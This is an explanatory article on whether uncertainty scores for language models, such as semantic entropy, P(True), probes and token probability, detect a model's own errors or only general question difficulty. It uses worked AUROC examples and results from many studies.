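# Do uncertainty scores detect a language model's own errors or only difficult questions?

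## What are the two things an uncertainty score could be detecting?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It answers questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, so readers often can't tell from the wording when it is wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for uncertainty scores, which are numbers that rise when the model is more likely to be wrong. Designing and testing these scores is called uncertainty quantification. A system with a good score could decline to answer when the score is high, or pass the question to a person.

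Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by how well it separates a model's wrong answers from its right ones. A score can do well on this test by detecting something about the model, such as that it lacks a particular fact, or something about the question, such as that it is so obscure that most models would get it wrong. Wrong answers get high scores in both cases, so the test can't distinguish between them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict which questions it could answer. They acknowledged in a footnote that it might be learning how hard a question is in general, and they ran the first experiment to tell the two possibilities apart.

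### The main kinds of score

In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) sort uncertainty scores by the stage of the model's processing they use. A score can use the hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that the network computes on its way from the question to the next word. It can also use the probabilities for the next word, which the model computes from the last of these hidden states, or the words and meaning of the resulting answer.

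Token probability is the simplest. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually chose gives the probability of the whole answer, and a low value counts as high uncertainty. Long answers come out with low values merely because they are long, so many researchers average the logarithms instead:

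score = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i, given the question and the earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remark that this averaging has some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

Token probability can also make a model look unsure when only its phrasing varies, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but divide the probability between them. Semantic entropy is meant to fix this. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to the same question and use a second language model to group the answers that imply each other. They then compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the share of probability in group c. In a simpler version, P(c) is the fraction of answers in the group, so the entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean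 Paris, 0.61 if seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon, and 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two cities.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced two scores obtained by asking the model more directly. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is computed from the question alone. To produce it, they sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question in a large trivia set, graded them, and trained the model to predict, through an added output, the share it would get right. A low value of either score means high uncertainty.

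Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either a number such as "90%" or a phrase such as "almost certain". Collecting it requires no access to the model's workings, though Liang and colleagues note that it is often too high. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's hidden states to predict whether the answer will be correct. In *Masked by Consensus*, for example, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fit a logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token of the question, which is computed before the model writes anything.

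### Marking the answers and computing AUROC

Most researchers test uncertainty scores against the correctness of the model's answers, because uncertainty has no true value to compare them with. The answers therefore have to be marked. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 91% marked answers automatically. Some automatic methods look for an exact match with a reference answer, and others count shared words. The most common is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads both answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the judge's only task is to decide whether the answer matches the reference, so it does not need to assess the facts independently.

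The choice of marker can change the result a good deal. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the measured performance of one token-probability score fell by as much as 45.9% when an LLM judge replaced a word-overlap measure. Ilia and Aziz compared seven scores under human and automatic marking. The score that ranked first under human marking often ranked fourth to sixth under the worst automatic markers. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), random marking errors affect all scores equally given enough data, whereas a systematic bias can favour one score over another. Only 14 of the 61 papers that used automatic marking had checked it against human judgement.

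Once the answers are marked right or wrong, about 60% of the papers in the same survey summarise a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones, with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer at 0.9 is above all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 is above two of them. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. A tie counts as half. A score with no information would average an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one reaches 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models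 and tasks, against 0.698 for P(True).

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would not change it, so a high AUROC does not mean that the scores can be used as probabilities. When each question has one answer, every pair compares answers to two different questions. Anything that varies between questions and is correlated with error will therefore raise the AUROC, whether or not it has to do with the model under study.

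### Three models and six questions

The following invented example shows a possible consequence of this. Model A is the target model, whose errors the score should predict. Models B and C have answered the same six questions.

| Question | Subject | Model A (target) | Model B | Model C | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Science | right | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | Science | right | right | wrong | 0.5 |
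| 3 | Science | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 4 | History | right | right | right | 0 |
| 5 | History | wrong | right | right | 0 |
| 6 | History | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |

The last column is question difficulty, which is the share of a reference group of models, excluding the target, that answer the question wrongly. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measure it this way with a group of eight models in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* They exclude the target because its own errors would otherwise count toward a measure that is supposed to be independent of them.

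The difficulty column can itself serve as an uncertainty score for model A. A's three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs. Questions 3 and 6 each score higher than all three questions that A answered correctly. Question 5 ties with two of them and scores lower than the third. Counting each tie as half, the total is 7 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.78, even though the score contains no information about model A. This works because models tend to fail on the same questions. A and B agree on five of the six here, and agreement is nearly as high in practice. Ashuach and colleagues compared three models of similar size and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

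Difficulty in this sense depends on both the question and the group of models used to measure it. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one set of mathematics problems but only 0.52 on another. Using a different reference group would therefore somewhat change the difficulty scores and what they appear to explain.

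The difficulty score goes wrong on question 5, which B and C answer correctly and A does not. A misses two of the three history questions, and its earlier results might show the same weakness. A target model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses by topic or type of question is its performance profile. If A's past results do show this weakness, an outsider who has them could add, for example, 0.6 to the score of every history question. Question 5 would then rank above questions 1 and 2 and tie with question 4, raising the AUROC to 8.5 out of 9, or 0.94. The outsider would not need to look inside A. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, build predictors on this principle by training a language model on roughly 10,000 of a target model's past results.

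The remaining pair is questions 4 and 5. Both are about history and have a difficulty of 0, but A answers only one correctly. Perhaps A retrieved the fact it had learned in training for one question and failed to for the other. If its hidden states show this, and an outsider could not have worked it out from the two questions, a score computed from those states could rank question 5 above question 4 and raise the AUROC to 1. This is called privileged information, meaning information about the target model's correctness that is in its internal states and unavailable to an outsider with the same question.

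Ashuach and colleagues divide a hidden state into a public part and a private part. The public part covers what any model could take from the question, such as its subject and the kinds of people or places it names. The private part covers things like whether the model retrieved a memory. A probe may use either part, so a score read from deep inside a model may reflect the question rather than the model itself.

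A score can detect more than generic difficulty without carrying privileged information, meaning information that an outsider could not learn from the model's record. For example, if model A is weak at history, a score that rose on every history question would separate some of A's right answers from its wrong ones among equally difficult questions. The same score would be wrong for a model that is good at history. Yet an outsider could learn everything in the score from A's past results. To show that a score detects more than generic difficulty, it is enough to hold difficulty fixed and check whether the score still works. Showing that it carries privileged information requires a comparison with an outsider who has both the question and the model's past results.

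Even then, any claim of privileged information depends partly on whether the outsider in the comparison was strong enough. A longer record might show that A is weak only in medieval history, and question 5 might be about medieval history. The apparent privileged information would then be a finer detail of A's performance profile.

### Scores made before the answer and after it

So far, the predictor has used only the question, as P(IK) and a probe on the question's last token do. P(True) is computed after there is an answer to inspect, which adds a fourth source of predictive power, the predictor's own knowledge of the right answer. Suppose that model B is the predictor and reads A's answer to question 5. B has the right answer itself, so it can flag the mismatch without any information about how A works or how hard the question is. On question 6 B is wrong too, and if it has made the same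 mistake as A, it won't flag the error. Kadavath and colleagues similarly distinguish P(True), which concerns a fact about the world, from P(IK), which is meant to concern the model.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much a model's answer helps predict whether that answer is right. They trained predictors on results from a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, first using the question alone and then adding the letter of the option the target model chose. The letter raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for predictors trained on one model's results and by 7 points for a predictor trained on eight models' results. The researchers attributed the gain to the predictor's knowledge of the subject. Adding the full response raised accuracy further, since a model's wording and elaboration also correlate with whether its answer is right.

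A comparison meant to detect privileged information is therefore cleaner when it is made before the target model answers, because a well-informed predictor cannot simply grade the answer. However, some information particular to the target model may appear only while it is answering, for example in the probabilities of the tokens it picks, and a test restricted to the question will miss it.

Semantic entropy falls between the two. It is computed from a set of answers, so it comes after the model has started to respond, but it doesn't involve judging any of them. As Ilia and Aziz point out, scores such as P(True) rate one response, while an entropy describes the spread of responses that the model might give. If seven of ten answers say Paris and three say Lyon, the value is 0.61 whichever city the user is shown. The predictor's knowledge of the right answer can have little effect on this value,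 but question difficulty can affect it, because a question on which one model's answers vary may well be one on which other models' answers vary too.

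## How high can AUROC go on question difficulty alone?

In the six-question example, a score that contained nothing about model A reached an AUROC of 0.78. A larger invented test shows what determines the AUROC of such a score. Most models find 100 of its 200 questions easy and the other 100 hard. The target model answers 90% of the easy questions correctly and 20% of the hard ones. The uncertainty score has only two values, low for every easy question and high for every hard one. Anyone who knew how other models had done could assign these scores without running the target model.

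The target model gives 90 wrong answers (10 easy, 80 hard) and 110 right ones (90 easy, 20 hard). Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives 9,900 pairs.

| Wrong answer is to | Right answer is to | Pairs | Which has the higher score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hard question | an easy question | 80 × 90 = 7,200 | the wrong answer |
| an easy question | a hard question | 10 × 20 = 200 | the right answer |
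| an easy question | an easy question | 10 × 90 = 900 | tie |
| a hard question | a hard question | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | tie |

Counting each tie as half, the total is 8,450 out of 9,900, an AUROC of 0.85. That is higher than the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, though on different questions. Yet the score can't help anyone decide which answers to the hard questions to trust, because all the hard questions have the same score. The AUROC is 0.5 within the hard half, and also within the easy half.

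The AUROC for the whole test is a weighted average over two sorts of pair. About 25% of the pairs (2,500) come from the same half, where the score is at chance. The other 75% (7,400) come from different halves, where the wrong answer has the higher score 97% of the time:

AUROC = 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.85

Now suppose a researcher adds some information about the target model. The score still ranks every hard question above every easy one, but within each half it now ranks a wrong answer above a right one 70% of the time:

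AUROC = 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.90

Going from 0.50 to 0.70 within each half is a large improvement, but it raises the total AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.90. Even a perfect ranking within both halves would raise it only to 0.98. Someone who saw only the totals would probably think the two scores were similar, although the one with 0.85 uses no information about the target model.

The same counting works for any mixture of questions. If a score reflects each question's chance of getting a wrong answer and nothing else, its expected AUROC on a large test is

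AUROC = ½ + D / (4m(1 − m))

where m is the overall error rate and D is the average difference in the chance of error between two questions drawn at random. In the example m is 0.45. Two random questions come from different halves half the time, and then their chances of error differ by 0.7, so D is 0.35 and the formula gives 0.85 again. If the model had answered 80% of one half correctly and 60% of the other, the result would be 0.62. If the chance of error were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would be 0.83.

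The highest AUROC that difficulty alone can reach therefore depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. It approaches 1 as they separate into ones the model always gets right and ones it always gets wrong. The same score can have a much higher AUROC on questions of varied difficulty than on questions of similar difficulty.

### Predicting errors from the question's wording

Real questions don't come labelled as easy or hard, so a predictor has to estimate their difficulty. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a predictor could do using only the question's wording. Their target model was Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Their predictor was built on sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which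 turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its topic and form.

A small classifier, trained on sBERT embeddings of the questions, predicted whether Llama-3-8B had answered them correctly. This question-only predictor, which had no access to Llama's answers or hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts. It reached 0.70 on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two facts, and 0.67 on Mintaka, whose questions were written by crowd workers. On three other sets it scored between 0.68 and 0.69.

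Seo and colleagues call this figure the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, and use it to correct the results of probes. A probe on Llama's hidden state can use both question-side and model-side information, which correspond to the public and private parts that Ashuach and colleagues distinguish. The researchers assume that sBERT captures the question-side part about as well as Llama does. They also assume that it is too small to know many facts itself, so that whatever it does know is unrelated to what Llama knows. This lets them estimate the model-side part by subtraction:

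model-side contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE

On ParaRel their probe reached 0.89, which leaves 0.06 for the model side. On Mintaka it reached 0.77, which leaves 0.10.

The AQE paper describes the subtraction as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. A contributor's Shapley value is its average gain over all the orders in which the contributors could join. Here the contributors are question-side and model-side information, so the Shapley value of model-side information is the average of its gain when added to question-side information and its gain when used alone. AQE uses only the first gain. Measuring the second would require a hidden state with all information about the question removed, which nobody knows how to produce.

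### Topic, question type and incomplete answer keys

Seo and colleagues point to several shortcuts to explain why such a small encoder does so well. A shortcut here is a feature of a question that correlates with error and is easy for a classifier to recognise.

One is the question's domain, or topic. On many of ParaRel's domains, Llama-3-8B is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so a classifier that recognises the domain can usually predict whether the answer is right. In the formula, D is large. This probably explains why the AQE is so much higher on ParaRel than on the other sets.

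Accuracy also varies with the type of question. On Mintaka, Llama-3-8B was right on 73% of yes-or-no questions, where a guess succeeds half the time, and on 40% of questions with a numerical answer. A classifier can identify the type from the question's wording.

A third shortcut comes from incomplete answer keys. One ParaRel item asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If many questions about people's fields have incomplete keys, a classifier can learn to predict failure on questions of this type. Predicting these marking errors raises the AUROC just as predicting real errors would. The marking errors would also look like question difficulty, since every model is graded with the same answer key.

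The researchers then tried to remove the first two shortcuts, question type and domain. They dropped yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka, and comparison questions, which ask for a yes or no or a choice between two options, from HotpotQA. They then split the data so that no domain in the test had appeared in training. They did the same split for Explain, their own dataset, which asks the model to explain a named person, place or work.

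| Questions | Change | AQE before | AQE after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | new domains in the test | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | comparison questions dropped | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | both changes | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Explain | new domains in the test | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The question-only predictor dropped close to chance on ParaRel and HotpotQA. The probes also dropped, which suggests they had relied on some of the same shortcuts despite having access to Llama's hidden states. The pattern was similar for the larger Llama-3-70B, whose AQE on ParaRel fell from 0.86 to 0.53.

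However, a test on new domains still mixes easier domains with harder ones, and the classifier has had no chance to learn which are which. A predictor that used other models' results on the same questions might still do well. The AQE of 0.58 on ParaRel therefore measures what this classifier could carry over to unfamiliar topics, and difficulty alone could support a much higher AUROC. Some of the drop on ParaRel may also come from the questions, because the test questions before and after the change are different.

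### Popularity of the subject

Even within one domain and question type, some questions are about famous people and others about obscure ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, to study this, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was right 16% of the time, and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 was right 19% of the time. The larger model did only slightly better, so obscurity is a kind of difficulty that models share.

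*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a subject's popularity predicts errors across questions that differ only in their subject. It used four sets of questions, each with a single template: the birth years of basketball players, the founding years of football teams, the directors of films and the performers of songs. It measured popularity by the number of site links on the subject's page in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The tests covered three sizes of Llama-2, an older model from Meta.

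Across the twelve combinations of model and question set, popularity alone had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.77. The probability the model assigned to its answer had a higher AUROC, between 0.75 and 0.93. The gap was narrowest on football teams, where popularity reached 0.77 and the model's probability 0.83 for the 13-billion-parameter version. It was widest on songs and films, where, for example, popularity had an AUROC of 0.55 and the model's probability 0.75 for the largest model on films.

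A link count from a public database therefore captures, alone, part of the signal in the model's own probability. The rest of that signal might be specific to the model, or it might reflect some other kind of difficulty that link counts don't measure.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues could also predict a basketball player's popularity from the attention weights on the player's name, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. A score read from a model's internal workings may therefore work partly because it reflects popularity.

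In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided subjects into three groups by monthly page views. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 5% of questions about the least popular group and 52% about the most popular. In a test drawn equally from those two groups, the formula above gives popularity an AUROC of 0.79. Yet 48% of the answers about the most popular subjects were wrong, and a score based on the popularity group would not warn of any of them.

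A model's confidence can also depend on how often its answer appears with the subject of the question. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), Ni, Bi and colleagues counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both. On questions about films and songs, all six models they tested gave higher token probabilities to answers that shared more documents with the subject. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.61 after the researchers controlled for the popularity of the subject and of the answer. The relationship also held among wrong answers, although it largely disappeared for a third set of questions about basketball players' birthplaces, where players and cities rarely appear together. A predictor that sees only the question can't use this cue, but an outsider who also has the answer could look up the document count.

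### Problems with subtracting AQE

Subtracting one AUROC from another treats AUROC as a sum of separate contributions, which it isn't. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, so if AUROCs could be added, two useless scores would together reach a perfect 1. Subtraction avoids this problem, but the size of the difference still depends on the mixture of questions.

In the two-halves example, information about the target model raised the AUROC within each half from 0.50 to 0.70 and the total AUROC by 0.05. If all the questions had been equally difficult, the same information would have raised the total by 0.20, because every pair would have been like a pair within one half. A researcher who subtracted the AUROC from difficulty alone from the total would conclude that information about the model contributed four times as much, even though the score contained the same information in both cases.

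This matters for the ParaRel result, where the gap between the probe and the AQE doubled from 0.06 to 0.13 when the test domains were new. Seo and colleagues suggest that a probe uses more model-side information when question-side information is less helpful. The gap could also have grown simply because the question-only predictor no longer ranked most of the pairs correctly. On Mintaka, the gap was about the same after the changes, and on Explain it fell from 0.15 to 0.07.

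Seo and colleagues do not compute an AQE for scores based on token probability. They argue that a single number is too compressed to hold much high-level information about the question, so it must mostly reflect the model. In support, they found that such a score generalized well to new domains when they told Llama-3-8B to answer in one word. On ParaRel, its AUROC on the new domains was 0.73, slightly above the probe's 0.70.

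A single number can capture question difficulty. The easy-or-hard score has only two values and reaches an AUROC of 0.85 with no information about the target model. A token-probability score that tracked the popularity of the subject might also hold up on new domains, because every domain has famous and obscure subjects. The stability of token-probability scores across domains is evidence that they don't depend on recognising familiar topics, but it doesn't establish that they reflect the model.

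#### What a small encoder misses

The choice of sBERT creates a further problem. Seo and colleagues wanted an encoder that knows few facts, but recognising a difficult question can take knowledge. A reader has to know that a footballer is obscure to see that a question about him is hard. Large language models seem to have this kind of knowledge. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge the popularity of named entities, and the models' judgements followed how often each name occurred in the training text more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia.

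A large outside model could therefore detect that a name is obscure, while sBERT might detect only that the question is about a footballer. The AQE would then be too low, and the subtraction would attribute to the target model information that any large model could get from the question. A stronger test would use another language model as the question-only predictor, as Xiao and colleagues do.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested a more capable encoder, an OpenAI model that represents each question by 3,072 numbers. The study used these representations to train a separate classifier for each of six target models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 and beat a probe on the target's own hidden states for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. The probe was simple, based on the difference between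 the average hidden state for right answers and the average for wrong ones, so a more flexible probe might have closed the gap.

The order reversed when the researchers applied the same predictors to other kinds of questions without retraining them. On questions asking which country a city is in, the question-only predictors fell to between 0.66 and 0.71, while the probes scored 0.73 to 0.88. On simple arithmetic, the question-only predictors were mostly below chance, and the probes scored 0.78 or higher. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, neither did much better than chance.

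Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues show that the hidden states contain useful information that their classifier did not learn from the embeddings. They conclude that this information is about the model's own competence and is not in the question's wording. But it could still be public information. For example, how well known a city is would be useful for both trivia and geography questions. Another language model's hidden states might have transferred just as well, but the experiment did not test this.

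A richer encoder does not always help, either. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, trained question-only predictors for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They paired four ways of turning a question into numbers, from counts of short word sequences to the same OpenAI encoder, with each of three classifiers. Most of the 492 predictors were close to chance, only a few came near 0.7, and no encoder was consistently better than the others.

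These figures may be low because the questions vary little in difficulty for these models, or because they vary in ways that the encoders do not detect. Other models' results on the same questions could distinguish these explanations, but the question text cannot.

#### Difficulty and performance profile

The sBERT classifier has no access to Llama's hidden states, but it is trained on Llama's results. In the ParaRel experiment, its training data were 5,575 questions, each labelled by whether Llama-3-8B had answered it correctly. If Llama is unusually bad at some topic, the classifier can learn that as well as which questions are generally hard. Its AUROC therefore reflects both generic difficulty and Llama's performance profile. Seo and colleagues illustrate the domain shortcut with such a profile, that of a model that is strong in science and weak in history.

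This makes the AQE too broad for measuring how much of a score is generic difficulty. It is not a fault when looking for privileged information, because the performance profile should then be subtracted too.

Popularity can affect models differently, even though it looks like a property of the question alone. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared three models on 600 entities, measuring popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about each one. From the least to the most popular group, DeepSeek V3.2's precision, roughly the share of its output that was correct, rose from 0.37 to 0.48. GPT-5.4's precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62, and Llama 4 Scout's changed little.

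A predictor trained on DeepSeek's results could thus learn to rate statements about popular entities as more likely to be correct, and one trained on GPT-5.4's results could learn the opposite. To isolate generic difficulty, a researcher would have to train the predictor on other models' results and test it on the target model.

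## How closely do uncertainty scores follow what other models find hard?

Question-only predictors show how well difficulty can predict errors, but not whether the scores researchers use depend on difficulty. Bao and colleagues tested this by computing several scores from one model's responses and comparing them with the share of other models that got each question wrong.

The eight reference models are all open and range in size from Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.3-70B. Each model answered 500 competition mathematics problems from each of two sets, HARP and E2H-AMC, and each was the target model in turn.

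Perturbation inconsistency measures how much a model's answer changes when a problem is reworded. The researchers used a language model to reword each problem in seven ways, for example by reordering the premises, turning the problem into a dialogue or translating it into Chinese. The target model answered all seven versions, and the score is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that don't match. They also tested solution length, semantic entropy over seven answers to the original wording, and mean token entropy, which averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole response.

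The table gives each score's rank correlation with difficulty, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The last two columns are averages over both sets, the first for only the problems the target model got right and the second for only those it got wrong.

| Score | HARP | E2H-AMC | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
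| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Scores based on how much the answers vary follow difficulty about twice as closely as mean token entropy does. Solution length follows difficulty just as closely as those scores, although it isn't a measure of confidence. Small differences between rows mean little, because the first two rows average over four target models per set and the other two over eight.

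The correlations on HARP are high considering how much the models disagree about which problems are hard. Across all 35 ways of splitting the eight models into two groups of four, the median correlation between the groups' difficulty rankings was 0.46 on HARP. One model's inconsistency therefore followed the other models' failures about as closely as one group's ranking followed the other's, though the comparison is rough because seven models give a steadier measure of difficulty than four. On E2H-AMC the median was 0.82, well above the correlation for any of the uncertainty scores.

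### Problems the target model got right

A correlation with difficulty does not prove that a score detects difficulty instead of the model's own errors. In the earlier test with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, the target model got 10 easy questions and 80 hard ones wrong. A score that detected these errors perfectly would be 1 for the 90 wrong answers and 0 for the rest. Because most of the errors are on hard questions, this score would have a rank correlation of 0.70 with difficulty, higher than any in the table.

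The problems that the target model got right are therefore more informative. A perfect error detector would give them all the same score, regardless of difficulty. The real scores tended to be higher on the problems that more of the other models missed, and for perturbation inconsistency this correlation was only slightly lower than for all problems. The correlation can't come from tracking the target model's errors, because the model made none on these problems. A high score on one of them is a false alarm for a user deciding which answers to trust.

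The inconsistency score could still be tracking something about the target model. Bao and colleagues sorted the problems by whether a single answer was right, but a model can get a problem right once and still often get it wrong. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a HARP problem about a complex number in its original wording, while six of the other seven models missed it. On seven rewordings, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice, for an inconsistency score of 0.81. That high score matches the problem's difficulty for other models, but it also correctly indicates that Qwen3-8B is unreliable on this problem.

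Suppose that in the two-halves test a score equals the target model's own chance of error, 0.1 on every easy question and 0.8 on every hard one. Among the 110 right answers, the score would be higher for the 20 answers to hard questions than for the 90 answers to easy ones. It would correlate perfectly with difficulty, although it measures only the target model's reliability. The results for right answers thus rule out a score that responds only to actual errors, but not one that responds to the model's own reliability. To separate reliability from difficulty, a researcher would have to put each question to the target model many times and look at the questions where its error rate differs from that of other models.

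In another HARP example, the score reflects how easy the problem was for other models but doesn't flag Qwen3-8B's error. The problem gives √(x+2) = 2 and asks for (x+2)². Qwen3-8B got it wrong in the original wording but right in all seven rewordings, so the inconsistency was 0. The other seven models all got the problem right.

Among wrong answers generally, the correlations fell to between 0.14 and 0.21, so the scores did little to distinguish errors that most models make from errors that few others make. If most of a model's errors are on hard problems, the problems it gets wrong vary less in difficulty, and this narrower range may explain part of the drop in correlation.

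### Other tasks and human difficulty

Bao and colleagues also tested perturbation inconsistency on reading comprehension, logical deduction and multiple-choice exam questions, with three models on each. All nine correlations with difficulty were positive, from 0.24 to 0.48, so the pattern extends beyond mathematics, though it is weaker on these tasks. Token entropy was less dependable, as its correlation with difficulty changed sign for several combinations of model and task.

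"Difficulty" here means difficulty for language models, which only partly matches difficulty for people. The share of the eight models that missed a problem correlated with human difficulty ratings at 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC.

Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Are You Doubtful?*, used this overlap to predict how many students would answer an exam question correctly. They gave each question to nine open models, with the options in up to ten orders, and recorded the average probability each model assigned to the correct option and how often it chose that option. On a psychology exam, guessing the average for every question gave a typical error of 16.7 percentage points. A predictor that used only the question's text reduced this to 14.8, and adding the models' results reduced it to 13.6. On an English reading exam, the text alone was no better than guessing the average, and adding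 the models' results reduced the error from 18.4 to 16.5.

These gains are real but small. They also don't come from uncertainty alone, because the probability of the correct option is low both when a model is unsure and when it is confidently wrong. Users can't compute this probability without the answer key. Zotos and colleagues add that the method needs models that can answer the questions without being completely confident, a condition that becomes harder to meet as models improve.

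### Asking a model how hard a question is

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* that a model's own rating of a question's difficulty barely predicts the model's errors. This link is weaker than might be expected if difficulty predicts errors and uncertainty scores follow difficulty. The researchers had 21 models rate questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading exam and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test, then used each model's ratings as an uncertainty score for its own answers. The average AUROC was 0.56, and GPT-5 did best, at 0.67.

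Li and colleagues asked models to rate difficulty as a teacher or test designer would, and concluded that models lack the introspection to predict their own failures. But rating difficulty for students is a different task from predicting one's own errors. On the medical exam, difficulty for the models, measured by their actual results, had a correlation of only 0.13 with difficulty for students. Among the third of questions that students found hardest, about 70% were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. A model that rated difficulty for students perfectly would therefore flag many questions that it would answer correctly. GPT-5's ratings matched student difficulty less well than those of the older GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.34 against 0.44) but were better at predicting the model's own errors (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.57).

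Two features of the experiment probably lowered the AUROC further. The models had the correct solution while rating each question, so their ratings could not reflect any difficulty in finding it themselves. The ratings also clustered, and on the SAT questions the only options were easy, medium and hard. Many pairs of right and wrong answers would therefore have had the same rating, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

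Bao and colleagues also asked models for a rating, but of how hard a problem would be for a strong AI model, and they did not show the solution. These ratings correlated with difficulty at 0.47 on HARP and 0.39 on E2H-AMC. When the models were asked how likely they were to answer correctly, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.29. So the models could judge to some extent which problems other models would miss, though the variation in their answers predicted this better on both sets.

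The two findings are compatible because a model's behaviour while answering can reflect how hard a question is for models, even if its opinion of an exam question does little to predict its own errors. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Bao and colleagues compared their ratings with other models' failures and Li and colleagues compared theirs with each model's own failures.

### Why models fail on the same questions

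One model's uncertainty can follow other models' failures only if the models tend to fail on the same questions. A high rate of agreement, such as the 75 to 80% that Ashuach and colleagues found, doesn't establish this, because two accurate models will often both be right by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency that corrects for this:

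error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from the two models' accuracies if their errors were independent. In the six-question example, models A and B agree on five questions, or 83%. A is right half the time and B two thirds of the time, so chance agreement is 50% and the error consistency is 0.67.

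Recent models' errors can overlap even more. On *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark of passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong, and 27 of those passages were the same. If the errors had been independent, the two models would have shared two or three. Their error consistency is 0.75, and on only 16 passages was one model right and the other wrong.

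The overlap seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using a stricter measure that also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that mistakes were more alike at higher levels of accuracy. To check whether question difficulty explained this trend, they grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, so capable models seem to share particular mistakes and not just a general tendency to fail on hard questions.

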